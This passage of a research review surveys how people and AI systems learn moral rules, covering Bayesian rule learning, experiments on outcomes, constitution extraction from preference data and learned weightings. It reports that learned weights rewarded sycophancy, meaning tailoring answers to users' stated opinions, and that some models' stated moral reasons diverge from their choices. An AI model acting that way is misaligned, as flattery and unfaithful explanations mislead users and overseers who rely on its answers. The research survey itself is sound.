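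Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that one example was enough for this narrow reading. The size principle alone can't easily explain that, because one rebuke in the paint example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have noticed that most of the rules they know concern acts, and so expect the same of a new rule. They call this general expectation an *overhypothesis*. If nine of the ten rules a person has learned concern acts, the odds that a new rule does too are 9 to 1 before any example and 18 to 1 after one.

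An innate bias towards rules about acts would also explain the result, but an overhypothesis should change with experience. Ayars and Nichols found that learning three rules that also covered allowing an outcome changed what people expected of the next rule. With the invented numbers above, three such rules would reduce the starting odds to 9 to 4 and the odds after one example to 4.5 to 1.

All this depends on how the examples reach the learner. Adults probably notice a child who kicks over a paint pot more often than one who lets a tilting pot fall. If they noticed the second only a tenth as often, three rebukes for spilling would favour the narrow rule by just 1.1³, or about 1.3 to 1, because even under the broad rule nearly all the rebukes would be for spilling. MedEthEx's designers chose the cases before the ethicist judged them, so the choice didn't depend on the true rule, and the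 size principle gives no reason to prefer a narrow rule there.

### Whom a rule binds, and what it leaves open

A rule can also cover only some people. Partington and colleagues cite a report that the Mbuti people of central Africa thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. Some psychologists hold that children automatically treat a group's habits as rules for that group alone. In one set of studies, an experimenter told children that imaginary creatures called Hibbles eat red berries and others called Glerks eat purple ones. Most children then said it was "not okay" for a Glerk to eat red berries.

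Partington and colleagues propose that people learning a rule weigh whether it applies to one group or to everyone. If two groups are equally large and four violators in a row all belong to one of them, the examples favour the narrower rule by 2⁴, or 16 to 1. The team showed 480 adults and 120 children members of one of two unfamiliar groups breaking an unfamiliar rule, and asked whether the rule also applied to others. The adults and the seven- and eight-year-olds adjusted their answers to the statistical evidence, while the five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone regardless. Both adults and children chose the rule for everyone more often than a Bayesian model with no initial preference would.

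Learners also have to decide about acts that no rule mentions. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, gave 120 adults a story about a farm with four barns and a rule book for mice. The book has only two rules, one about the red barn and one about the yellow barn. The adults rated a visit to the green barn on three scales from 1 to 6. The table gives the average ratings, with each row based on 40 adults.

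| The two rules | Permissible | Obligatory | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice are allowed to visit the red and yellow barns | 1.93 | 1.34 | 5.02 |
| Mice must not visit them | 5.74 | 2.36 | 1.52 |
| Mice must visit them | 4.02 | 1.32 | 2.68 |

Two permissions led people to infer that everything else was forbidden, and two prohibitions led them to infer that everything else was allowed. Both inferences are reasonable if the author of the rule book was informative, since someone who wanted to forbid only the green barn would have said so. In a logic program, these defaults would be two rules with negation as failure:

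`forbidden(A) :- not permitted(A).`
`permitted(A) :- not forbidden(A).`

The adults used the form of the examples to choose between these two rules, whereas an ILP designer normally fixes the default in advance.

The results for obligations were less clear. Adults leaned towards allowing the visit, but their permissibility rating was not significantly above the midpoint of the scale. In a simpler version with 103 children aged four to six, those who heard obligations drew the opposite inference to the adults.

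### Thirteen dilemmas with consequences

Nichols argues that parents tell children most rules rather than leaving them to learn from good and bad experiences, the way a rat learns to avoid an electrified corner of its cage. May agrees that experience alone can't explain moral rules but thinks it helps people learn the exceptions, which parents rarely specify. For instance, people find out that nobody gets punished for a white lie and that they don't much mind being told one.

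In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) tested whether consequences change how much adults rely on moral rules. Across four online experiments, 2,328 participants each made decisions in 13 dilemmas, most loosely based on real events. In one, a ferry is sinking and a man frozen with fear or cold blocks the ladder to the deck. Pushing him off will probably kill him but let the people behind him escape. A moral rule forbids pushing him, but cost–benefit reasoning favours it.

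After each decision, the participant read what happened and rated how good or bad it was. The experimenters had randomly assigned each participant to one of two conditions. In the first, the choice favoured by cost–benefit reasoning always turned out well and the choice that followed the rule always turned out badly. In the second, the outcomes were reversed. For example, if a participant in the second condition pushed the man, the man's foot caught the ladder and brought it down, and all the other passengers died. If the participant left him alone, he soon fell off by himself and the others escaped.

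In the first experiment, with 387 participants, the share who chose the cost–benefit option rose from 51.8% in the first dilemma to 68.2% in the last when such choices turned out well. When following the rule turned out well, the share choosing the cost–benefit option fell from 55.7% to 44.3%. Each dilemma was new, so participants were already applying something they had learned from earlier dilemmas. Their ratings of how morally right each action was changed less consistently than their choices.

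Maier and colleagues also looked for effects outside the 13 dilemmas. Participants completed one questionnaire on whether it is acceptable to harm some people for the greater good and another on commitment to moral rules. They also divided £200 between two charities, knowing that the experimenters would carry out one randomly chosen person's decision. One charity promotes trials that infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine research, and the other supports conventional medical research. The table compares the two conditions for all participants. An effect size *d* of 0.5 means the group averages differ by half a standard deviation.

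| Experiment | Participants | Acceptance of harm for the greater good | Commitment to rules | Donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 387 | *d* = 0.56 | – | – |
| 2 | 380 | *d* = 0.42 | *d* = 0.17 | *d* = 0.17 |
| 3 | 834 | *d* = 0.52 | *d* = 0.20 | no significant effect |

All the significant effects were in the expected direction. In the second experiment, people who had seen cost–benefit choices succeed gave an average of £97.70 to the charity for infection trials, and the others gave £86.73. This difference only just reached significance (*p* = 0.047), and the third experiment didn't detect an overall effect on donations, although it had twice as many participants and three pairs of charities. The change in people's stated views on sacrificing some for others is much better established than the change in their donations.

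### Did they learn about strategies?

A participant who sees a push go well could conclude that weighing costs and benefits works, or that acting is better than standing by. To distinguish these two lessons, Maier and colleagues made acting the cost–benefit option in eight dilemmas and the rule-following option in the other five. In one of the five, a vet must decide whether to quit a job that involves experiments on animals.

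They then fitted several mathematical models to each person's choices. In one, each strategy has a value, which changes after every decision by the same formula as IRON's running score, with the participant's rating of the consequences as the reward. In the model that fitted best when cost–benefit choices succeeded, the person instead estimates how often each strategy turns out well. Suppose someone starts as if they had already seen two good and two bad results from each. After five good results from cost–benefit reasoning, the estimate for it is 7/9, or 0.78, while the estimate for rules stays at 0.50. The probability of using cost–benefit reasoning next time is

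1 / (1 + e^(−τ × (0.78 − 0.50))),

where τ measures how strongly the person favours the strategy with the better estimate. With τ at 5, the probability is about 80%.

Models of learning about strategies best explained 86% to 93% of participants when cost–benefit reasoning succeeded, but only 28% to 42% when following rules succeeded. Most participants in the second condition seemed to be learning whether to act. Maier and colleagues suggest this is because cost–benefit reasoning is a single strategy that applies to every dilemma, while the relevant rule changed between dilemmas, so someone who learned to trust "do not kill" couldn't apply it to a dilemma about fraud. None of their models represents learning about particular rules, so these percentages can't confirm that explanation.

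The fourth experiment tested whether the effects persisted outside the original study. An average of two hours after the dilemmas, 727 participants completed the questionnaires and donation decisions in what looked like an unrelated study by other researchers. Among people whose choices gave strong evidence of learning about strategies, the condition still affected both questionnaires and the donations. This makes it unlikely that participants were just giving the answers they thought the experimenters wanted.

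But the comparison has a weakness that the whole-sample results don't share. The experimenters assigned the conditions at random, but participants' own choices determined who counted as a strategy learner. Someone already inclined to weigh costs and benefits may count as a learner when that strategy succeeds, because they adopt it quickly, but not when it fails, because they are slow to give it up. If so, the learners in the two conditions differed before the experiment began, and that difference explains part of the apparent transfer.

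Maier and colleagues also infer that at most about 5% of people are strictly deontological, meaning that they would follow moral rules however badly doing so had turned out, because only about 5% of participants showed no learning. This inference seems too quick. One of the dilemmas was whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders, and a person could become more flexible about that but still refuse to push anyone off a ladder, whatever the consequences.

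### A rule, its rank, and whether to use rules at all

Suppose Ben breaks his promise, goes to the accident and saves a life. He might learn that emergency aid outranks promises, or that weighing benefits generally works better than following rules. Only the second lesson would make him more willing than before to lie to a friend to spare her feelings, so a later choice of that kind would help show which one he had learned. Both lessons differ from learning the rule about promises itself, including whom it binds and whether it also forbids letting someone else's promise be broken.

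The experiments on the size principle measured what people take a rule to cover, but not how much the rule matters when it conflicts with another. Nichols and Mallon (2006), in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, found that participants distinguish between whether an action violates a moral rule and whether it is wrong all things considered, so someone can learn what a rule forbids without learning when to break it.

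Maier and colleagues measured reliance on rules in general. Their participants saw many rules do worse or better than cost–benefit reasoning, but never saw one rule repeatedly take priority over another. None of these experiments taught people which of two rules takes priority and then tested them on new cases, as Law and colleagues did with ILASP and interview timetables. *A computational theory of learning moral weights* comes somewhat closer with a model in which agents learn from consequences how much weight to give to different people's welfare, but the agents are simulated. Maier and colleagues propose experiments that keep one rule constant across dilemmas, which would at least show whether people learn when to set that rule aside.

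### Does learning well make the result right?

These findings describe how people arrive at moral views. Suppose a child has heard 20 rebukes for causing harm and none for allowing it. The child has excellent evidence that the adults' rule covers only acts. But unless the adults are right, the rebukes don't help the child judge whether it is permissible to let someone drown.

*Learning social rules* makes this objection. It accepts that narrow generalisation is sensible for arbitrary rules and even for laws, but holds that people should also ask whether a moral rule has a purpose and serves it. Its example is a law that lets men but not women vote or own property. A child who saw only men vote could correctly infer that only men may vote. But it is hard to find a purpose for the restriction that is less arbitrary than distinguishing between people with odd and even birthdays.

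Nichols replies that the way people learn a rule can still count in its favour. In *Rational Rules* (2021), he argues that crucial parts of morality have "rational credentials" because people acquire them by the same kinds of inference they use elsewhere. According to May, this argument is aimed at critics of common-sense morality such as Peter Singer and Joshua Greene, who trace some of its distinctions to emotional reactions, for example an aversion to harming someone at close quarters. If people learned the distinction between acting and allowing by sound inference from evidence, the critics' argument against it is much weaker.

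The reply defends against this criticism and also gives some positive support. People are usually justified in believing what they have carefully inferred from others' testimony, unless they have reason to doubt it. In ethics, though, they often do. As May points out, the evidence in Nichols's account is mostly what parents or society count as a violation, and whole societies have been wrong about that. Agreement doesn't remove the problem. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, found that people treat consensus as evidence that a moral claim is universally true. In a society that unanimously excluded women from voting, then, a learner could reason well and conclude that the exclusion was right everywhere. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* similarly argues that philosophers shouldn't appeal to intuitions without giving reasons to trust them,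 even if sophisticated learning produced them.

Nichols also argues that some moral rules are rational because they help people achieve common goals. For instance, rules about acts are easier to follow and enforce. This argument bears more directly on whether to keep a rule, but it requires evidence that the rule helps and a judgment about whose goals count.

People can also correct what they were taught. May's example is the rapid change in Americans' attitudes to gay people. The change occurred across age groups and religious denominations, so it can't be mainly due to new generations learning different rules. He thinks many people came to respect a gay child or friend and then saw that they couldn't consistently reject other gay couples. This resembles Rawls's test of whether people give up a verdict when they see that it conflicts with a principle they accept. It differs from inferring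 a rule's scope from examples.

Learning from consequences also needs a further argument, even though it doesn't depend on what society calls a violation. In the experiments by Maier and colleagues, chance decided which stories a person read. Two similar people could end up with different views about sacrificing some for others because one had read that the man's foot caught the ladder. Both may have responded sensibly to the stories, and two-thirds of participants in the fourth experiment said the task was informative about the real world, but neither person had learned anything about how often real sacrifices save lives. Maier and colleagues say they don't know whether rules or cost–benefit reasoning works better in real life, and that the answer probably depends on the domain.

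Real consequences would be better evidence, though they are rarely as clear as in the experiment, where one strategy always succeeded. Like the care robot, a person would need to try each strategy many times to detect a modest difference, and few people face that many similar dilemmas. People also have to judge which consequences are good. In Maier and colleagues' study, participants' ratings were impartial enough for learning to favour choices that saved more people. But the simulated agents with learned moral weights can face an environment that rewards exploiting strangers. An agent that learned from its own gains there would probably give strangers less weight over time, even if it correctly identified the results of its actions.

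## Language models: extracting written principles from judgments

The participants in Maier and colleagues' experiments never had to state what they had learned. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can write a principle as a sentence. It can also read cases in ordinary language, so nobody has to choose predicates to describe them first.

The judgments usually come from raters who compare two chatbot replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers use thousands of these choices to train and rank models, but each choice records only which reply the rater preferred. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model judges replies by it. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) instead derives a short constitution from the raters' choices. Most of the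 choices concern style and usefulness, so the principles are often not moral ones, but the same steps would work on pairs of actions.

### From choices to a constitution

1. A language model reads a pair of replies, with the winner marked, and proposes rules of at most ten words that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for every pair. A second prompt asks for rules that pick out bad replies, in case raters rewarded a bad quality.
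2. Many of the rules are nearly identical, so the program groups them by similarity of meaning.
3. It keeps one rule from each group, at random.
4. The model applies each remaining rule to every pair and votes for the first reply, the second reply or "not relevant". The program compares the votes with the raters' choices.
5. The program discards rules that don't help to match the choices and rules that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones, much as Aleph scores a rule, and keeps the top few, usually five.

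To test the finished list, the researchers give it to a language model and ask the model to choose between replies. The table shows how often the model's choices matched the original ones, with and without the list. AlpacaEval contains ratings of replies to general instructions, Chatbot Arena contains choices by users of a public website, and PRISM contains ratings from a diverse group of people who discussed values and controversial topics with chatbots.

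| Choices to reproduce | Pairs in the test | With the list | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, on matters of taste | 30, also used to make the list | 87% | 38% |
| Invented, in line with common opinion | 30, also used to make the list | 92% | 100% |
| Invented, against common opinion | 30, also used to make the list | 84% | 0% |
| AlpacaEval | 65 new | 68% | 73% |
| AlpacaEval, with every choice reversed | 65 new | 66% | 27% |
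| Chatbot Arena, user A | 12, also used to make the list | 93% | 83% |
| Chatbot Arena, user B | 9, also used to make the list | 94% | 89% |
| PRISM, group A | 30, also used to make the list | 77% | 58% |
| PRISM, group B | 80, also used to make the list | 61% | 57% |

Only the AlpacaEval rows test the lists on new pairs. With the original choices, the model did slightly better without a list, because its own choices were already similar. The reversed choices are a better test because the model has to depart from its usual choices to match them, and there the list raised agreement from 27% to 66%. But reversing the model's own choices gave 72%, so the single rule "pick the worse reply" would have done at least as well as the five extracted ones. For the two Chatbot Arena users, the lists added only about one correct choice out of 12 for user A and half a choice out of 9 for user B.

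Testing is essential because a language model can explain almost any choice plausibly, and many of its explanations don't hold for other pairs. When Findeis and colleagues skipped the testing steps (4 and 5) and picked rules at random, agreement with the reversed AlpacaEval choices fell from 66% to 41%.

Because the lists are readable, a reader can also check them against the data. One of the rules behind the invented choices on matters of taste was supposedly to prefer green to blue, but the best list, which matched 29 of the 30 choices, favours blue. The choices themselves apparently favoured blue too, since ten of the pairs tested the colour rule and a list that got all ten wrong could have matched at most 20.

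### More freedom than ILP, fewer guarantees

ILASP can return only rules that a person has written or permitted, whereas this method can return any quality that a language model can describe. It still has a hypothesis space, though a less visible one. The ten-word limit leaves little room for exceptions, and the 10% threshold removes rules about rare circumstances, which are often what an ethical rule is meant to cover. If only one promise in twenty conflicted with an accident, the program would discard the rule that excuses Ben.

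The method also doesn't guarantee a complete or consistent list. A list with 68% agreement gets about a third of the choices wrong, and its principles may conflict. There can also be more than one good list. Findeis and colleagues ran the method six times on random samples of AlpacaEval. Three of the lists included a rule in favour of wordy or repetitive replies, while one included a rule in favour of concise ones.

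ILP systems that tolerate noise share both weaknesses, but anyone can work out which cases their learned rules cover. The cases covered by a written principle such as "Select the response that is overly general and vague", however, depend on what the model reading it classifies as vague.

Findeis and colleagues also warn that a principle may match the raters' choices without having guided them. Someone who picks the longer reply may want the extra information and not care about length.

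### Which principle wins

The judging model is instructed to follow the principles that apply and to choose at random if none does. The instructions don't cover conflicts between principles. The principles are listed in order of net correct votes, but this is a poor guide to priority. In Chatbot Arena, the rule in favour of overly long replies applied to 97% of the pairs and was right in 57% of those, a net gain of about 14 correct votes per 100 pairs. The rule in favour of numbered lists applied to 46% and was right in 62% of those, a net gain of about 11. Length therefore ranks first, although the rule about lists is more accurate when it applies. The priority between them should depend on which reply raters prefer when a long reply competes with a short one that has a numbered list, and neither figure shows this.

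Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, argue that a list of principles is not yet a decision rule. They kept the principles fixed and compared ways of combining them: letting a language model judge freely after being given the list, taking a majority vote among the principles, and taking a "priority vote", which followed whichever applicable principle had been most accurate in training.

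The way principles are combined can change the answer in Ben's case. Suppose the extracted principles are to keep promises, to avoid inconveniencing friends and to help people in danger. Under a majority vote, Ben should go to the meeting, by two to one, but under a priority vote he should go to the accident if the principle about danger has the best record. A language model might give either answer, depending on what it learned before it saw the list.

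The fourth method was a decision tree, a set of nested if-then questions that a conventional program learns from the votes. Here the language model turns text into facts, and a separate learner finds the rules. A tree can express an exception, such as "follow the promise principle unless the danger principle applies". The table shows how often each method reproduced unseen choices, averaged over three datasets and six sets of models. The last column shows results after the team refined the principles by dropping weak ones early and asking a model to rewrite middling ones based on cases where they had succeeded or failed.

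| How the principles combine | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judges freely | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Several of these differences are unreliable because the margins of error are two or three points. The disagreements between methods are larger. With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote chose the same reply in only 73% of pairs, so the verdict on about a quarter of the pairs depended on the method of combining the principles. Refining the principles raised agreement to 78%. Clifford and colleagues suspect that the language model fills gaps in vague principles with its own preferences, and that some of its accuracy therefore doesn't come from the list.

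The trees did poorly partly because counting votes requires a large tree. Clifford and colleagues prove that, for odd *d*, a tree needs at least 2^((*d*−1)/2) end points to reproduce a majority vote among *d* principles. With 29 principles that is 16,384, while a priority vote needs only 59. Small trees therefore tend to become priority rules, and with the refined principles they agreed with the priority vote on 95.5% of pairs. Majority voting scored slightly higher, which makes sense if the quality of a reply depends on many small virtues. It would be a dangerous model for ethics, where a threat to someone's life should not have the same weight as each of the other considerations.

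An ILP system could also take the votes as facts and learn exact rules with exceptions from them, but the votes vary between models and between runs. When two different language models both marked a principle as relevant, their votes on which reply it favoured matched only about 72% of the time. Votes from repeated runs of the same model matched about 81% of the time. Dovier and colleagues had a similar problem when they considered using ChatGPT to encode judgments.

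### Learned weights that people can edit

Other successors give each principle a weight. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), a language model lists reasons for either option in many moral dilemmas and condenses them into ten dimensions. One is privacy, which runs from public exposure to keeping personal matters private. The program scores each option on every dimension, and a person's choices determine each dimension's weight for that person.

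Suppose keeping a friend's illness secret scores 2 points higher on privacy than telling her family, but 1 point lower on care for others. If Hana's weights are 0.5 for privacy and 2 for care, the total in favour of secrecy is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 2 = −1. The model gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e), or 27%, that Hana will keep the secret. If her weight for privacy were 1.5, the total would be +1 and the probability 73%.

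If Hana keeps the secret, her reason may be privacy, loyalty or dislike of the family. The program therefore displays what it has inferred in words and lets her confirm, remove or change it. Her edits move the weights closer to her own account of her values. GenEth prompts an ethicist for a new feature when two cases contradict each other, whereas here a person can correct the reason for a single choice without changing the choice.

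Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on moral dilemmas with 450 people. A model restricted to the ten named dimensions predicted new choices better than one restricted to random combinations of features, and people's edits could improve the predictions. Participants also preferred the profiles that the method produced. However, the dimensions found for moral dilemmas, films and wines captured only about 14% to 17% of the variation between options. Much of the rest is probably irrelevant wording, but the model also gives no weight to morally important details outside the ten dimensions. Accuracy here also means predicting what a person will choose, even if that person would choose badly.

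Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, took the principles from a document and learned only the weights. They used a language model to turn Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, 89 of which they used in their experiments. Three smaller models each scored possible replies on these criteria and ranked the same replies using the constitution as a guide. A statistical program then found the weights that best predicted the rankings. Like MedEthEx's ethicist, each model supplied both the scores and the verdicts that the scores were meant to explain.

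Once the weights are explicit, a developer can change a priority directly. The team raised the weight for fulfilling requests, chose the highest-scoring reply to each prompt under the new weights and trained the model on those replies. The models became more helpful but also more harmful. Changing the weights for liberal and conservative arguments shifted the models' political leanings, even on topics that the training had left out. The learned weights also rewarded sycophancy, meaning adapting an answer to the user's opinion. After the team penalised it, the models' answers depended much less on what users said they believed.

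These weights have the limits of any weighted sum. Enough points for helpfulness can make up for a harm unless someone sets the weights to prevent it. Each criterion must also count in the same direction in every case, so Gaebler and colleagues have separate criteria for excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback, much as an ethicist using GenEth would have to separate innocent pleasure from malicious pleasure. The method doesn't determine what the weights should be, and the team leave that to whoever builds the model.

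### Verdicts without a written rule

A language model can also learn to give moral verdicts without producing any principles. The Allen Institute's Delphi is the best-known example. It approved of killing one person to save 100 people but not to save 101, and there was no faulty rule to find and correct. Its designers could add judgments about larger numbers, but they would have to guess where the next such error was.

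An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, start from a moral theory instead of people's verdicts. They took 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed, each with two possible actions. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each dilemma as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, choosing an action each time, which gave 2,040 worked examples. An and Du then used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely, to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to follow one chosen theory. They rewarded it for picking the action Claude had chosen under that theory and for reasoning in the manner of the theory.

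On new dilemmas, the model's alignment score rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and by 0.450 for deontology. These are not percentages of dilemmas. The score first measures how far the model's choices match each theory's labels, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then applies a formula, softmax, that turns the three results into shares of 1:

share for theory *f* = e^(*s_f* / τ) / (e^(*s_1* / τ) + e^(*s_2* / τ) + e^(*s_3* / τ)).

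A smaller τ exaggerates the differences. If τ were 1, the share could range only from 0.16 to 0.58, so no gain could exceed 0.42. An and Du report larger gains, so τ must have been below 1, and the model's choices may have changed much less than the scores. Also, the deontological label favours the first action in about 75% of the dilemmas in the evaluation set, so a model that always chose that action would match about three-quarters of the labels.

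The direction of the change still suggests that the model learned something that carries over to new dilemmas. It learned Claude's reading of each theory. Rawls's warning about circularity applies because the labels were produced by applying a principle, so they can't be evidence for it.

### Do the stated reasons decide the verdict?

MoralReason rewards a model for its reasoning as well as its choice, but a model could learn to produce both without the reasoning leading to the choice. The same doubt applies to every extracted principle, because a list that matches a model's stated reasons is of little use if something else determines its choices.

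*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 language models to six classic dilemmas, including one about a broken promise. Other language models assigned each response to one of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The two highest stages accounted for 86% of responses, compared with about 20% for human adults. The models gave much the same kind of reasons whatever the dilemma.

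Stated reasons and choices were strongly associated overall, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, most clearly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, combined high-stage reasons with choices that seemed to belong to a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues call this moral decoupling and treat it as a logical inconsistency. That is too strong, because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, and people at the same stage can make opposite choices. Nor does the overall association show that the stated reasons guided the choices, since a model that chose first and then wrote a suitable justification would also produce it.

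The stated reasons often change within a single answer. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had three models reason in four steps and had another model divide 100 points among five moral theories at each step. The theory with the most points changed from one step to the next 55–58% of the time, and only about one answer in six kept the same leading theory throughout. The reasoning isn't arbitrary, since a randomly chosen leading theory would change 80% of the time and stay the same throughout in fewer than one answer in a hundred. Many of the changes may be slight, because the leading theory most often received only about 35 points, when an even split would give each theory 20.

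Mixing theories may even improve agreement with the benchmark. In a separate experiment, six models judged 100 cases with step-by-step reasoning and agreed with the benchmark's answers 60.8% of the time. When Huang and colleagues made them use a single theory, agreement fell to 53.4%, about the same as without step-by-step reasoning. The lower figure is an average over five theories, and a theory well suited to the cases might have done better. Still, the drop is a reason to doubt that a principle from one theory, or a model trained to follow one, would reproduce ordinary moral judgments.

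To find out what causes a verdict, researchers have to change something and see whether the verdict changes. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, did this inside three models with seven or eight billion parameters each. She asked about each action in two ways, once mentioning a social rule and once mentioning effects on people. One direction in the models' internal activity varied with the wording of the question, and another, almost independent direction varied with whether the action was acceptable.

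Pushing the activity of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, along the first direction changed its judgments. When a question mentioned a rule and the action was acceptable, the push multiplied the odds of the answer "acceptable" by about e^2.025, or 7.6. If the model had given that answer a probability of 2%, the push would raise it only to about 13%, and the verdict would stay the same. Overall accuracy rose from 61.3% to 65.0%.

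So the framing of a question leaves a trace in the model's internal activity that affects the answer, but this trace isn't yet a moral principle. On 32 newly worded questions, a detector based on the internal activity identified the framing 59% of the time, compared with 75% for a simple keyword search. Shi therefore claims only that the models are sensitive to styles of moral reasoning, not that they have adopted rules or a concern for consequences.

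Researchers can also change the case rather than the model. To score sycophancy, Gaebler and colleagues remove the user's stated opinion from the prompt, collect new replies and check whether the substance has changed. This tests a reason more directly than asking the model to explain itself. To test an extracted principle about promises, one could remove the promise from a case and ask for the verdict again. Ben should go to the accident with or without a promise, so an unchanged verdict in his case would not show whether promises count. Anna's case would be more informative, because without the promise there is nothing wrong with staying at home.

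## How a learned moral rule can be tested

Removing the promise from Anna's case can show whether a verdict depends on the promise, but not whether breaking a promise is wrong. People may judge a learned rule correct by any of four standards, and each requires different evidence.

| Standard | What it requires | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The rule gives the same verdicts as the people who judged the cases | Unseen cases judged by the same people; pairs of cases that differ in one feature |
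| Coherence | The rule's verdicts don't contradict each other | Logical checks, which need no human verdicts |
| Acceptance | The people affected accept the rule once they understand it | Their own answers, after they have read the rule and seen what it does |
| Truth | The acts that the rule classifies as wrong are wrong | No direct test |

Agreement with judges, coherence and acceptance are each insufficient to show that a learned rule is morally right. A rule that agrees perfectly with its judges also reproduces their mistakes. A rule that always favours the taller person is coherent but unjust. People may accept an unjust rule because they have never known another, or reject a just one because it takes away a privilege. Some people affected by a rule, such as a patient in a coma, can neither accept nor reject it.

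These tests still provide some evidence. Incoherence is the most conclusive, because if a rule makes each of two acts strictly better than the other, at least one of those verdicts is false whatever the moral truth is. Agreement among careful judges is also evidence, as it is among witnesses, if they didn't all get their opinions from the same source.

Relativists identify moral truth with what a society agrees on, and constructivists identify it with what people would accept under fair conditions. If relativists are right, agreement within the society settles whether a learned rule is correct, but no test on cases can establish that relativism is right. No survey meets the fair conditions that constructivists require.

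### What a clean score is worth

A majority of the ethicists in the Ethical Turing Test agreed with GenEth on every question, including about 11 that it hadn't trained on. If a rule's true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, its probability of getting all 11 unseen cases right is (1 − *p*)^11. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.24, so a perfect score excludes only error rates above about 24% at 95% confidence. GenEth also had a separate principle for each domain, and for driving, which had two new questions, a perfect score excludes only error rates above 78%. Excluding error rates above 5% requires 59 cases without an error, and excluding those above 1% requires 299.

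These figures apply to a rule that somebody fixed before looking at the cases. A learner chooses its rule because it fits them, and with enough candidates some bad ones will fit by luck. Let ε be the highest acceptable error rate. A rule with a higher rate fits *m* independent cases with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^*m*, which is less than e^(−ε*m*). If the hypothesis space *H* contains |*H*| rules, the probability that any bad one fits is at most |*H*| × e^(−ε*m*). Keeping this below a small number δ requires

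*m* ≥ (ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

ILASP had 93,996 candidate rules for beatings and personal injury. To choose one with an error rate of at most 5%, at 95% confidence, it would need (11.45 + 3.00) / 0.05, or about 289 judgments. A single rule fixed in advance would need about 60, and the other 229 are needed because ILASP chooses among so many candidates. Dovier and colleagues had about 22 judgments, for which the formula guarantees only an error rate below 66%. Without the approximation the bound is 48%, hardly better than tossing a coin. ILASP can also combine candidates, which gives it more programs to choose from. If a learned program may contain up to three candidates, the requirement rises to about 711 judgments.

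The bound covers the worst case, and the rules that ILASP learned may be much better than it guarantees. Testing them on judgments held back from training can show whether they are, and needs fewer judgments than the bound does. If the rules make no errors on 59 unseen judgments, that gives the 5% limit however many candidates the learner considered.

The bound assumes that the cases are independent and come from the same source as those the rule will later be applied to. MedEthEx's designers picked their five patients. Judges who follow precedent copy each other, so ten decisions may contain little more information than one. The bound also assumes that the labels are correct. If a tenth of them are wrong at random, even a perfect rule has practically no chance of matching all 289. Finally, the space of candidate rules must include a correct one, or there may be no candidate that fits the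 cases.

If some labels are wrong or no candidate rule is correct, the learner has to tolerate some mismatches. Estimating every candidate's mismatch rate to within five percentage points then takes about 3,028 cases, by the corresponding bound (ln|*H*| + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²). All these rates measure how often a rule disagrees with the judges' verdicts, so even a million clean cases would show only how well the rule agrees with the judges.

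### Changing one feature

A learner can score well by relying on a clue that happens to accompany the right verdict. *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* describes classifiers trained on Moral Stories, a collection of short stories about acceptable and unacceptable acts. The classifiers were initially 99.8% accurate. Small edits that reversed the correct label, some of only three to five words, reduced their accuracy to as low as 51%, about the same as guessing.

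A pair of cases can also differ in a detail that should make no difference. In *Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026), a language model plays Alex, who has accidentally been credited €30 and must decide how much to return. The prompt first describes a good, neutral or bad act by Alex on an unrelated occasion. Across 120 such decisions, these histories systematically changed the models' choices. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites a similar finding by Shaw and colleagues, in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

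However, deciding that a difference is irrelevant takes judgment. For example, a model that has a dishonest Alex keep the money may be portraying the character consistently rather than judging what Alex should do.

When a rule is readable, a tester can also look for features it lacks. For example, the tester could apply the care robot's insulin rule to the case twice, once with Dave agreeing and once with him refusing, and would get the same verdict both times.

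### Checking the logic

A program could find the two-way preference in GenEth's driving principle without any human verdicts, and it could also check for transitivity. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to choose the worse of two briefly described wrongs. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty or fairness. Each model judged 12 sets of pairs, covering six levels of severity and both orders of presentation.

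In 60% of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the principles matched the choice that the model favoured in every pair. This fell to 13% of the sets when the model also had to favour each choice with a probability of at least 90%. The 60% result is far above chance. Seven principles form 21 pairs, which allow 2^21 = 2,097,152 patterns of choices, and only 7! = 5,040 of these fit a strict ranking, so a model that chose at random would produce one about 0.24% of the time.

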